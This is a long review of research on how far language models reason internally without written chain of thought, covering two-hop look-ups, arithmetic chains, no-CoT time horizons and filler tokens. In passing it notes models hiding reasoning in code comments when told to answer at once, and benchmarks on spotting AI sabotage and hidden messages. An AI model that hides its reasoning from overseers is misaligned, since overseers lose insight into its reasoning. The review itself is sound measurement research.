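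The amount of training data needed depends more on the number of possible combinations of relations than on the number of look-ups. Twenty relations can form 400 pairs and 160,000 sequences of four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two places, 20,000 training questions were enough for four hops. The linking entities appeared one after another in successively higher layers, and the number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops. The model seems to have learned to do the look-ups one after another rather than combine them in pairs, which would take fewer steps.

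### Facts that a larger model learns separately

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned four pretrained models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on invented facts about 693 pairs of spouses, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on this question for the other 243 pairs.

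All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them in writing. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance. Balesni, Korbak and Evans suspected that the two facts were stored in the wrong order, with the second in lower layers than the first. They trained only the lower layers of Llama on the first facts and only higher layers on the second, but this didn't help. An extra training target that rewarded the model for representing the spouse in a middle layer didn't help either. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

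The outcome changed when one of the facts was real. For example, Llama learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to say who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing out any steps. It knew almost all of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it failed on many questions even when it knew both facts. But no document could have linked an invented person to Scala's creator, so the correct answers show that Llama combined the two facts internally.

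The models also did better than chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence, because the models can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly.

Nobody has fully explained why a real second fact helps. Wang and colleagues' work suggests that pretraining may have stored that fact in the upper layers as well as the lower ones, but the experiment on layer order shows that having facts in the right layers isn't enough. Balesni, Korbak and Evans think the form of the linking entity may matter. Learning "Russ is married to Hay" produces a vector suited to writing the word "Hay", which may not work as the starting point for another look-up. Venuto and Venuto's result also suggests this, since the facts needed to be in a format that the second look-up could use.

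The fine-tuning data may also have contained too few combined facts. It had one for every two single facts, a far lower ratio than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The failure with two invented facts may therefore reflect the short fine-tuning more than a limit on what a language model can learn.

Models can also be slow to learn multi-step computation from ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to eight billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of web text and tested them on prompts of seven short sentences. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Only the eight-billion-parameter transformers clearly beat this,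 with about 50%, and mixing in 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage. When the prompt stated the year directly, all the models were almost always right.

Llama 3 8B, which is the same size but was trained on about 15 times as much text, did answer some two-hop questions when both facts were in the prompt. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it fits Allen-Zhu's view that the skill emerges late in training. He recommends including two-hop examples from early in pretraining.

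### Arithmetic in order and out of order

Two-hop questions have only one linking fact. To study longer chains, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on additions and subtractions such as "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d", where the model had to give the value of c without writing out the steps. All arithmetic was modulo 23 (after 22 the numbers start again at 0) so that every number fitted in one token. Training problems had one to five steps. Lin and colleagues kept calculations from the training data out of the test so that the model couldn't recall intermediate results.

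When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every test problem of up to five steps. It also got 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, although it had never seen problems that long. Each step took up six tokens, and the model failed completely when Lin and colleagues stopped each position from attending further back than that. Accuracy recovered rapidly once positions could also attend to the previous step. Swapping internal vectors between problems showed results moving from the end of one step to the end of the next, in higher and higher layers, which is good evidence of hidden serial reasoning.

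Lin and colleagues then trained a model on the same equations in random order. It still solved all two-step problems, but accuracy fell to about 40% at five steps, whatever order the test problems used. On five-step problems in the normal order, the model got 92% right when it never had to subtract a variable, 20% when it had to once, and 5% or less when it had to more than once.

The model had apparently learned to add up the numbers with their signs, which works for "b=a−3" but not for "b=3−a". This is a shortcut in the sense of the previous section, because a sum can be computed in any order. Training also didn't produce a slightly better shortcut that would have handled all the problems. Subtracting a variable only reverses the sign of everything before it, so a model could keep track of the sign and still combine steps in any order.

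The title of Lin and colleagues' paper therefore describes only half of their results. They call the first model's method a shortcut too, because it never had to determine which equation came next. But the model computed each value from the one before, which is what matters for hidden steps. It had not learned to sort the premises and calculate in the same pass.

### Finding a method and carrying it out

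A model may be unable to learn a long chain of steps from scratch even if it could carry one out. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) distinguishes learning such a chain from carrying it out, using a path-finding task. The prompt lists the connections in a network with several equally long branches from a central point, and names the end of one branch. The model has to name the first point on that branch. It can do this by tracing the path back from the end, and no local feature reveals the answer.

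Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length and gave it only the final answers. A transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters learned to trace three steps but failed at four, and adding layers didn't help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are much larger, reached five steps. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven after seeing a few examples in its prompt. These counts are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

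Large language models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some trained on five-step problems could then solve problems of up to eight steps. The models had enough layers for eight steps but couldn't learn the method from eight-step problems alone. When the training text included the backward tracing, the models could do 20 steps after only 20 updates to their weights. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long paths did at least 15 steps in one pass.

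The likely reason is that a final answer gives almost no guidance until every step works. A model that gets four of six steps right usually gives an answer as wrong as if it had got none right, so training has nothing to reinforce. Gradually removing written steps during training solves this problem, and so does adding targets for running sums. Starting with short problems also helps, because each new length requires only one more step of a method the model already has. Yao and colleagues needed much less data when they trained on two-hop questions first, then three-hop, then four-hop. Mixing in the easier questions without this ordering helped only a little.

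*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows mathematically that such a schedule may need only a few stages. The task is parity, which a model can compute by combining bits in pairs, round by round. If training removes one round of written results at a time, k bits take log₂ k stages, or five for 32 bits. Padding tokens replace the text of the removed steps, so the number of positions stays the same.

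Without such help, the model needs a great many training examples that already combine the steps. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reviews earlier studies that similarly found that learning the separate facts is usually not enough, and that models also need training on questions that combine them.

### From small models to large ones

A success in a small model shows that the transformer design allows that kind of hidden calculation. If 12 layers can do seven dependent additions and subtractions, a model with 100 layers has enough layers to do them too. But a general model can't use all its layers for one task, and it may never have had comparable training. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) found that internalised reasoning can give a model useful representations that direct training doesn't produce, but that it works poorly on problems unlike those in training.

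Failures in small training experiments carry over to large models less well than successes do. Two-layer and 12-layer networks failed to learn four-digit multiplication from 80,800 examples that included no easier problems, while models trained on more varied data learned it. A large model's training text contains short problems, long problems and written solutions to both, and it may provide a good training schedule by accident. Developers can't easily check this, because nobody knows how often each combination of steps occurs in trillions of tokens.

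Small models can still suggest what to look for in large ones. After finding the subtraction errors in their own model, Lin and colleagues gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which had to answer immediately. All four did much worse when they had to subtract variables, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. The large models may have been using the same shortcut, but similar errors could have another cause, and Lin and colleagues didn't examine these models' internal computations.

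## How much large models can do when they must answer at once

Lin and colleagues could judge GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only by their answers, because outsiders can't examine the internal activity of most commercial models. Much of the evidence on large models is therefore behavioural. Experimenters forbid written reasoning, ask questions that people solve in several steps, and count the correct answers. This method works for any model and almost any subject, but a score doesn't show how the model reached its answers.

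### Keeping reasoning out of the output

Many models will answer immediately when told to, but testers usually add other restrictions. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, wrote a separate prompt for each benchmark and constrained the output format so that no reasoning could come before the answer.

In coding tasks, a model that must answer at once can still reason inside the code. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Opus 4.5 has worked on hard maths problems by writing long comments in a Python tool, printing something simple and starting again. Stricter prompts also forbid comments and any planning inside print statements. Ward and colleagues avoid most of the problem by basing their main results on questions with short answers.

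Many models also reason in tokens that the user doesn't see. Usage records normally show how many of these tokens a model produced, but users can't turn off the reasoning in some models, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Testers therefore write the beginning of Gemini 3 Pro's reply themselves, which usually makes it answer immediately, and they mark the reply wrong if any reasoning comes back with it. There is still a small risk that the model reasoned and the provider didn't return the reasoning.

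In *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked commercial models for long sums and made sure that each model failed on sums of some length, because a model secretly using a calculator would have answered them all correctly.

### Long sums and a choice of language

Sums of two-digit numbers were an early sign of how much a large model can calculate at once. In one example, a leading model of the time added twelve of these numbers, starting with 17 + 38 + 32, and gave the correct total of 449 without writing anything else. Chen and colleagues report that the most advanced models could add as many as 15. Small models got almost none of the five-number sums right, while larger ones got more than half right.

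The models can hardly have memorised these totals. There are almost six billion ways to choose five two-digit numbers in order, and each further number multiplies this by 90. But a correct total doesn't show how many dependent steps the model took, since 15 numbers can be added in pairs in four rounds rather than one at a time.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, made models answer through their choice of language. A typical prompt told the model to reply in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English otherwise, then gave it an unrelated task. The model had to make the comparison before writing its first word. Across 4,000 items on arithmetic, logic, social situations and other subjects, GPT-4.5 chose the correct language about 75% of the time, compared with 67% for Grok-2, 66% for Llama 3.1 405B and 22% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

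The correct language was never English, so a model could have scored well by always switching. To test for this, Hagendorff and Fabi ran 800 items in reverse, with English as the correct choice, and the models averaged 86.5%. This rules out constant switching, but it isn't strong evidence of reasoning, because a model that ignored the question and always replied in English would have scored 100%.

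Another test, with increasingly large numbers, had the same weakness. The prompt told the model to reply in English if a sum equalled a stated result and in another language otherwise, but the stated result was always wrong. It was also about 20% off, so a rough estimate was enough to reject it. Hagendorff and Fabi themselves suspect that GPT-4o mini, which averaged 86% on this test, relied on shortcuts.

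Even without shortcuts, these items require only a few sequential steps. In the arithmetic example, the model can compute both sums in parallel, compare them, and then choose a language.

### Turning scores into minutes

Scores on different tests are hard to compare because the questions differ in difficulty. The 50% time horizon puts them on a common scale. For each question, researchers measure or estimate how long a person would need. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. The curve has the form

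success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as the questions get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is the S-shaped logistic curve.

Suppose a model solves 80% of one-minute problems and 20% of 16-minute problems. The curve through these points has k = 1 and h = 4 minutes, since 1/(1 + 1/4) = 80% and 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. The horizon is four minutes rather than the ordinary average of 8.5 because the scale is logarithmic, and 4 is halfway between 1 and 16 on that scale. The model would still solve a third of eight-minute problems.

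In practice the fit uses thousands of questions. Ward and colleagues also correct for guessing and give every benchmark equal weight, so that a benchmark with thousands of questions doesn't outweigh one with a few dozen.

The minutes in a time horizon refer to a person's work and don't measure how long or how deeply the model reasons. A person needs several minutes to multiply two nine-digit numbers on paper, yet multiplication belongs to the constant-depth class TC0. A model may also remember a formula that a person has to derive. Time horizons are therefore better for comparing models than for counting hidden steps.

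### Competition mathematics

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published the first trend in time horizons for immediate answers, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on a set of fairly easy maths problems, and that the horizon of the best models had been doubling every nine months.

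The human times are estimates by Opus 4.5 itself, this time using written reasoning. It estimated how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Greenblatt thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable but said real measurements would be better.

If all the time estimates are twice as long as they should be, the horizons are too, and the doubling time doesn't change. But if the model overestimates the times only for hard problems, the trend would look too steep, because those problems separate the newest models from older ones.

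### Forty-three benchmarks

Ward and colleagues extended this work in June 2026. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, general knowledge, the use of software tools, and safety-related tasks such as finding hidden messages. They measured each question's difficulty in two ways.

The first is the average time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Records of human times already existed for some benchmarks. The researchers ran small trials for others and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest after showing it examples of real times.

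The second measure of difficulty uses reasoning tokens instead of human times. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing, tries each question eight times, and the question's difficulty is the number of reasoning tokens in the shortest successful attempt. This measure excludes questions that o3-mini never solves, but that makes little difference because models that answer at once rarely solve them either.

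Measured in human time, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of the best models has doubled every 373 days since 2019. Measured in tokens, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500, and the doubling time is 437 days. Ward and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times on random samples of the benchmarks, questions and answers. The 95% interval for the doubling time was 167 to 691 days using human time and 341 to 571 days using tokens. The token figure looks more precise partly because they allowed for errors in the human times but not in the token counts.

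The 1,500 tokens don't correspond to 1,500 hidden steps, because no ordinary transformer has anywhere near that many layers. Written reasoning also includes repetition, checking and connecting words, and a network can calculate in parallel some of what o3-mini writes in sequence.

The doubling time stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues left out any one model or added tasks with long answers and several turns. Separate estimates for different subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days, and Greenblatt's nine months for maths falls within that range. For only the questions with measured human times, the doubling time was 349 days, but the interval was wide, from 166 to 1,883 days.

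The length of the horizon is even less certain than its trend. The interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from under a minute to just over an hour. The questions that most influence the estimated horizon are those a model gets right about half the time, and for recent models these are mostly questions of one to three minutes. Almost all the short-answer benchmark tasks longer than half an hour require the model to detect sabotage by another AI system.

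If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about seven minutes (3,700 tokens) by 2028 and 25 minutes (12,000 tokens) by 2030. Even at the slowest doubling rate in the 95% interval, it would reach almost ten minutes by 2030. But the benchmarks contain too few long questions with short answers to measure a 25-minute horizon well.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, and think the result tracks reasoning well but imperfectly. They also call it a lower bound, because a model trained to reason in writing is rarely told to answer at once, and better prompts might raise its scores. The horizon could underestimate reasoning for that reason, but it could also overestimate it, because memorised answers and easy recall raise the scores without any hidden reasoning.

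### Why models that write improve faster

Time horizons were first used for agents, which can reason at length in writing and use tools over many turns. METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, reports that in its original data the horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Ward and colleagues compare their trend for immediate answers with a shorter doubling time for agents, 182 days. At that rate, the horizon for agents grows 16-fold in two years, compared with about fourfold for immediate answers.

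The two horizons grew at similar rates until GPT-4 appeared in 2023. Ward and colleagues conclude that most progress since then has come from written reasoning. This fits the limit on path length, which a model can extend only by writing tokens.

The two trends use different tasks, which could explain some of the gap. The agent tasks are mainly software tasks, many of which take hours. But when Ward and colleagues added multi-turn agent tasks to their own set, the doubling time fell only a little, so the choice of tasks probably isn't the main reason. Both trends also have the problem of relying on estimated human times. METR had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer.

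Extra layers can't account for all the progress in immediate answers. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that models' serial depth has grown about 22% a year, while the length of the tasks models can complete without chain of thought has roughly doubled each year. Newer models may know more facts and methods, do more computation in parallel, or waste fewer layers.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was far above this trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Astra had a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. At one doubling every 373 days, that increase would take more than three years.

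The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found a large improvement in its own tests, including on tasks where the model must answer immediately with a number and so can't reason elsewhere in its output.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the short-answer tests and six of the longer ones from Ward and colleagues' set, about 29,000 questions in all. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. This is a selection of the scores, in per cent:

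| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Harder puzzles of the same type (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Look-up chains | 63 | 100 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

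Astra got a new prompt that was better at eliciting immediate answers, which may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain a rise from 28% to 92%. Gains were small on sudoku and KenKen, which people solve by trying out values and backtracking, a process that is hard to fit into a fixed number of layers. On KenKen, Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds.

Astra's scores no longer fit a logistic curve well. It scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and there were too few long questions to show where its success rate falls. The standard fit to the short-answer questions gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval that has a lower bound of 13 minutes and no meaningful upper bound.

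To get a usable estimate, the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks with human times from two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This gave a horizon of 19 minutes, with an interval of eight minutes to an hour. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's success hardly varied, the horizon was nine minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks. When they start at two hours, the median estimate is 1.1 hours with one of them and 16 minutes with twenty. The testers argue that a score of zero is a reasonable assumption for very long tasks, given how badly Astra does on some short puzzles. But the data don't show that it would fail every two-hour task, and it already does well on some of the longest tasks in the set. It is safer to conclude that Astra's horizon is probably above eight minutes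 and that a single number describes it poorly.

Astra's immediate answers are reliable only on tasks much shorter than the headline horizons. Its 80% horizon, the length of task, measured in human time, at which it still succeeds four times out of five, is one minute on the real short-answer questions and 1.5 minutes with the imaginary ones added.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra improved so much. Its reported looped design is an obvious possible cause, but according to the technology news site Sify, the researcher Sebastian Raschka has warned that no public evidence confirms looping as the cause of its hidden reasoning.

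### Chains of remembered facts

Multi-hop questions give a better idea of how many dependent steps a model can take, because each hop depends on the result of the previous one. Greenblatt tested large models on real facts only, whereas *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* relied on invented ones. One of Greenblatt's questions was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

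He combined facts that web pages rarely mention together and used question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. He also avoided phrases like "17th US president", which appears so often next to Andrew Johnson's name that it hardly requires a look-up.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. With four hops, every model was at or close to chance. The Gemini and Opus scores are from prompts with irrelevant numbers after the question. Without those numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Opus 4 beat the newer Opus 4.5.

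Scores depended a lot on how well the model knew the facts. When Greenblatt switched to facts he considered more prominent, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, though Gemini's fell slightly. In another version, the prompt contained tables of all the facts needed. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

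So Opus 4.5 has enough layers for at least three successive look-ups in a table. Its trouble with remembered facts probably comes from having to find them in its weights at the right stage, whereas attention can read a table in the prompt from many layers.

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. One of his test questions was to add Euler's age at death to uranium's atomic number. By the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got this right in all 128 attempts, and on a larger set of such sums they scored 86% and 89%.

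The two facts in each sum don't depend on each other, so a model can look them up in parallel and then add them. Greenblatt also asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two facts, which requires another look-up after the addition. On these questions, Opus 4.5's accuracy dropped to 7% and Gemini's to 36%.

GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. One newly written question takes the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in his surname. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30%. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy was 70% and Sol's was 0%. Astra's accuracy fell to 62% when the question also described the Danube as "the longest river flowing through" Ulm, and to 20% when it in turn described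 Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

A person who knows these facts could probably answer even the longest version in under two minutes, whereas the maths problems that Astra solves about half the time take people half an hour. How long a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to how many remembered facts a model can chain together.

Astra may have skipped some of the steps by guessing, because few capitals have an airport named after an inventor. But if it had guessed every time, the longer descriptions of Belgrade shouldn't have reduced its accuracy from 100% to 20%.

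## Whether irrelevant text before the answer helps

Gemini 3 Pro did better on Greenblatt's two-hop and three-hop questions when irrelevant numbers followed the question. Filler tokens like these give the network more positions at which to compute.

### More room but no more layers

Adding a hundred dots after a question lets the transformer compute at a hundred more positions. Each of these positions can attend to the question, and the answer position can attend to them, but the dots can't increase the number of dependent steps the transformer can do in sequence.

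Extra positions may help even with a problem that looks sequential, because the network can prepare some later steps while it works on the first. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, it can form the rule 2x + 7 while it adds 4 and 17. With more positions, the network can do more of this preparation at once and has to fit fewer half-finished results into one vector.

Filler such as a row of dots helps only if the network computes different things at different dots. Since the dots are all the same token, the network has to divide the work by position, which it may not learn to do from ordinary text. The filler must also come after the question, because positions before the question can't attend to it.

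### Models trained to use dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) designed a task where adding dots before the answer can help. The model gets a list of numbers and has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero when each column of digits is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10, which ends in 0. At each dot, the model can add one pair of numbers in one layer and look for a matching third number in the next. The computation at one dot doesn't depend on the result at another, so a longer list takes more dots but no more layers.

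Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on ten million examples. On lists of 12 numbers, it got every answer right with dots before the answer. Without dots it got 66% right, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. They then took the model that used dots and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer of them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original number, so the dots' vectors contained useful results.

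The model needed unusual training to make use of the dots. In half of the training examples, the written sums of all the pairs replaced the dots, which taught the model a method whose parts can run in parallel. When trained with dots alone, it reached only about 71% on lists of 14 numbers, no better than with no dots. When Pfau and colleagues instead used written solutions in which each step depended on the one before, as in most human working, the dots did not help in eight of nine runs.

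Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well on ordinary questions with and without filler. Pfau and colleagues thought that later models might learn to use filler if natural text contained enough parallelizable problems and solutions.

### Counting and repeated problems

By the end of 2025, some models could use filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025) tested this on two sets of problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. One set is computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99. The other has 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American contest for middle schools. He avoided better-known competitions because Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of their problems right without reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorised the answers.

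Each prompt began with ten solved examples and told the model to answer immediately. After the problem came either a count such as "1 2 3", up to 100 or 300, or further copies of the problem. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Arithmetic, nothing added | Counting to 100 | Ten copies | Competition maths, nothing added | Counting to 300 | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
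| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 59 | 60 | 45 | 51 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44 | 52 | 55 | 37 | 44 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 57 | 60 | 39 | 46 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 32 | 68 | 46–47 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 26 | 33 | 27 | 29 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17 | 18 | 17 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 14 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 19 |

The strongest Claude and Gemini models gained most, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no measurable gain. The earliest model with a clear gain was Claude 3 Opus (2024), whose score on the competition problems rose from 19% to 22% with five copies.

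A little extra text provides most of the benefit. On arithmetic, a second copy of the problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 55%, ten copies raised it to 60%, and forty copies did no better than ten. Counting to 1,000 helped less than counting to 100. Greenblatt estimates that repeats lengthen the time horizon on the competition problems by a factor of about 1.3 for models that can use them. Since he found that the horizon of the best models doubled every nine months, this is equivalent to three or four months of progress.

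Greenblatt warns that filler may help only with arithmetic. Filler also raised scores on problems where arithmetic is a small part of what people find hard, but arithmetic could still be what limits the model there.

### Which models and tasks benefit

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) repeated the counting test on 13 models. Opus 4.5 again gained about 11 percentage points on arithmetic, and ten on multiplying two four-digit numbers. None of the seven open models clearly improved on arithmetic, but four gained between three and seven points on multiplication. GPT-5.5 scored over 98% on both tasks without filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

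The largest gain in that test is misleading. Opus 4.6 went from 62% to 92% on arithmetic when told to count before answering, but it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of those replies. Baherwani and colleagues discarded the replies that contained reasoning, and the problems that remained were probably the easier ones. They kept Opus 4.5 from writing out its reasoning by writing the beginning of the answer themselves, but Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this.

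The type of filler matters much more for some models than for others. Dots, counting and placeholder Latin all raised Opus 4.5's score on Greenblatt's competition problems to 50% or 51%. For the open model Qwen3.5-397B, a list of animal names cut multiplication accuracy from 91% to zero because the model produced long texts instead of short answers. Something similar may explain why counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53% to 32%.

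Filler gave DeepSeek V3 almost no gain on Greenblatt's arithmetic, but *Reading Between the Dots* found large gains on other tasks. One task gives the values of several invented variables and asks for a result that depends on two of them, such as "bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29?" Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on these problems from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's score on a slightly easier version from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 also improved from 54% to 72% when it had to recall one fact and add a given number to it, but only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall two facts and add them.

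Extra positions may help so much because the network has to do more than the four dependent operations in the equations. The prompt also contains variables that play no part in the answer, and the network has to find the right ones before it can calculate. It could do some of that searching in parallel, or combine the last few operations into one rule. We can't tell from the scores which of these it does.

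### How many operations the extra text is worth

A forum experiment from April 2026 measured the benefit of filler text in arithmetic operations, using 100 problems for each number of operations from one to ten. Without filler or written reasoning, Opus 4.5 got half the problems right at about 5.2 operations, compared with 3.8 for Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 and 3.1 for GPT-4.1.

The models then had to write "the quick brown fox" up to 240 times before giving the answer. Opus 4.5 improved by somewhat less than one operation. The experimenter also put up to 10,240 copies of the phrase into the reply in advance, and the gain never exceeded about 0.8 operations. Sonnet 4 improved slightly, and the two GPT models showed no clear gain.

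In the first version, Opus 4.5 ran well over a thousand forward passes before the answer, one for each token of the phrase. But the instructions fixed every word, so the model couldn't write down an intermediate value. The passes provided more positions with the same limited depth, so it is unsurprising that adding thousands of them soon stopped helping.

Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) directly compared extra room with extra depth in *The Temporal Residual*. They modified Qwen3.5-4B so that a second set of vectors passes from the top layer at each token to the bottom layer at the next. This lets the model continue a calculation from token to token without writing any of it down. They trained both the modified and the ordinary model on solutions in which filler replaced part of the working.

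On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the modified model got 21% right when it answered immediately and 40% after a thousand filler tokens. The filler didn't help the ordinary model, or the modified one when Cai and colleagues set the carried vectors to zero. So the filler helped this small model only when it provided more sequential steps.

### Why a second copy differs from dots

A repeated problem is irrelevant in that it adds no information, but it does more than add positions. Suppose a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. The network processes the names before the question, so how it processes them can't depend on which one is requested. If the whole prompt appears twice, the second copy of the names comes after the first copy of the question, so the network can use the question when processing those names.

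Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) report in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* that repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%. They tested seven models in early 2025, and repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length didn't help. Most of these models were older or weaker than those that gained from filler in Greenblatt's test, so the gains from repetition probably came from processing the prompt again with the question already in context.

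An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found that repeating the question made no difference on three sets of questions about facts and short texts. According to Leviathan and colleagues, it repeated only the question, so the network didn't process the rest of the prompt a second time.

In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 benefited almost equally from copies of the problem and from meaningless counting. Repeating the problem seems to add little beyond what counting does for this model, perhaps because filler tokens after a short problem can already use all of it. GPT-5.2 gained eight points on arithmetic from copies and only one from counting. Copies may make it easier for the network to divide up the work because they have a different token at each position, while counting is a row of similar tokens.

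### Extra computation or a change in how the model reads the prompt

Extra text could also raise scores without the model doing more work on the problem. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that a prompt offering "extra space to process the problem" might simply signal that a correct answer is expected. Greenblatt tested this on the competition problems. Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% with no filler and 45.8% when the prompt promised filler but included none. It scored 50.4% with unexplained filler, and 51.1% both with the usual explanation and when the prompt called the filler numbers "distractor tokens". The wording made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the tokens themselves.

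However, tokens can affect a network without doing any of the calculation. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put long rows of slashes before the question, so the model can't use them to process it. All six models they tested improved at least slightly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 72.3% to 74.6% on 500 competition problems.

Shi and colleagues explain the gains from adding slashes by noting that attention divides a fixed total weight among the positions it reads. The slashes take a small share from the real words and add nearly the same vector everywhere, which moves some values inside the first layer away from zero. Shi and colleagues obtained similar gains by shifting those values directly, with no extra text. So some benefits of meaningless text don't require extra computation on the problem.

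This makes results from small models hard to interpret. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted spaces, dots, dashes and other characters into prompts for open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained the most, up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions, which they took as a sign that filler makes up for limited capacity. But Greenblatt found the opposite pattern, with weaker models gaining little or nothing. Jang and colleagues also found that filler positions sometimes attend to the question or the answer options, but this doesn't show that the network computes anything useful there.

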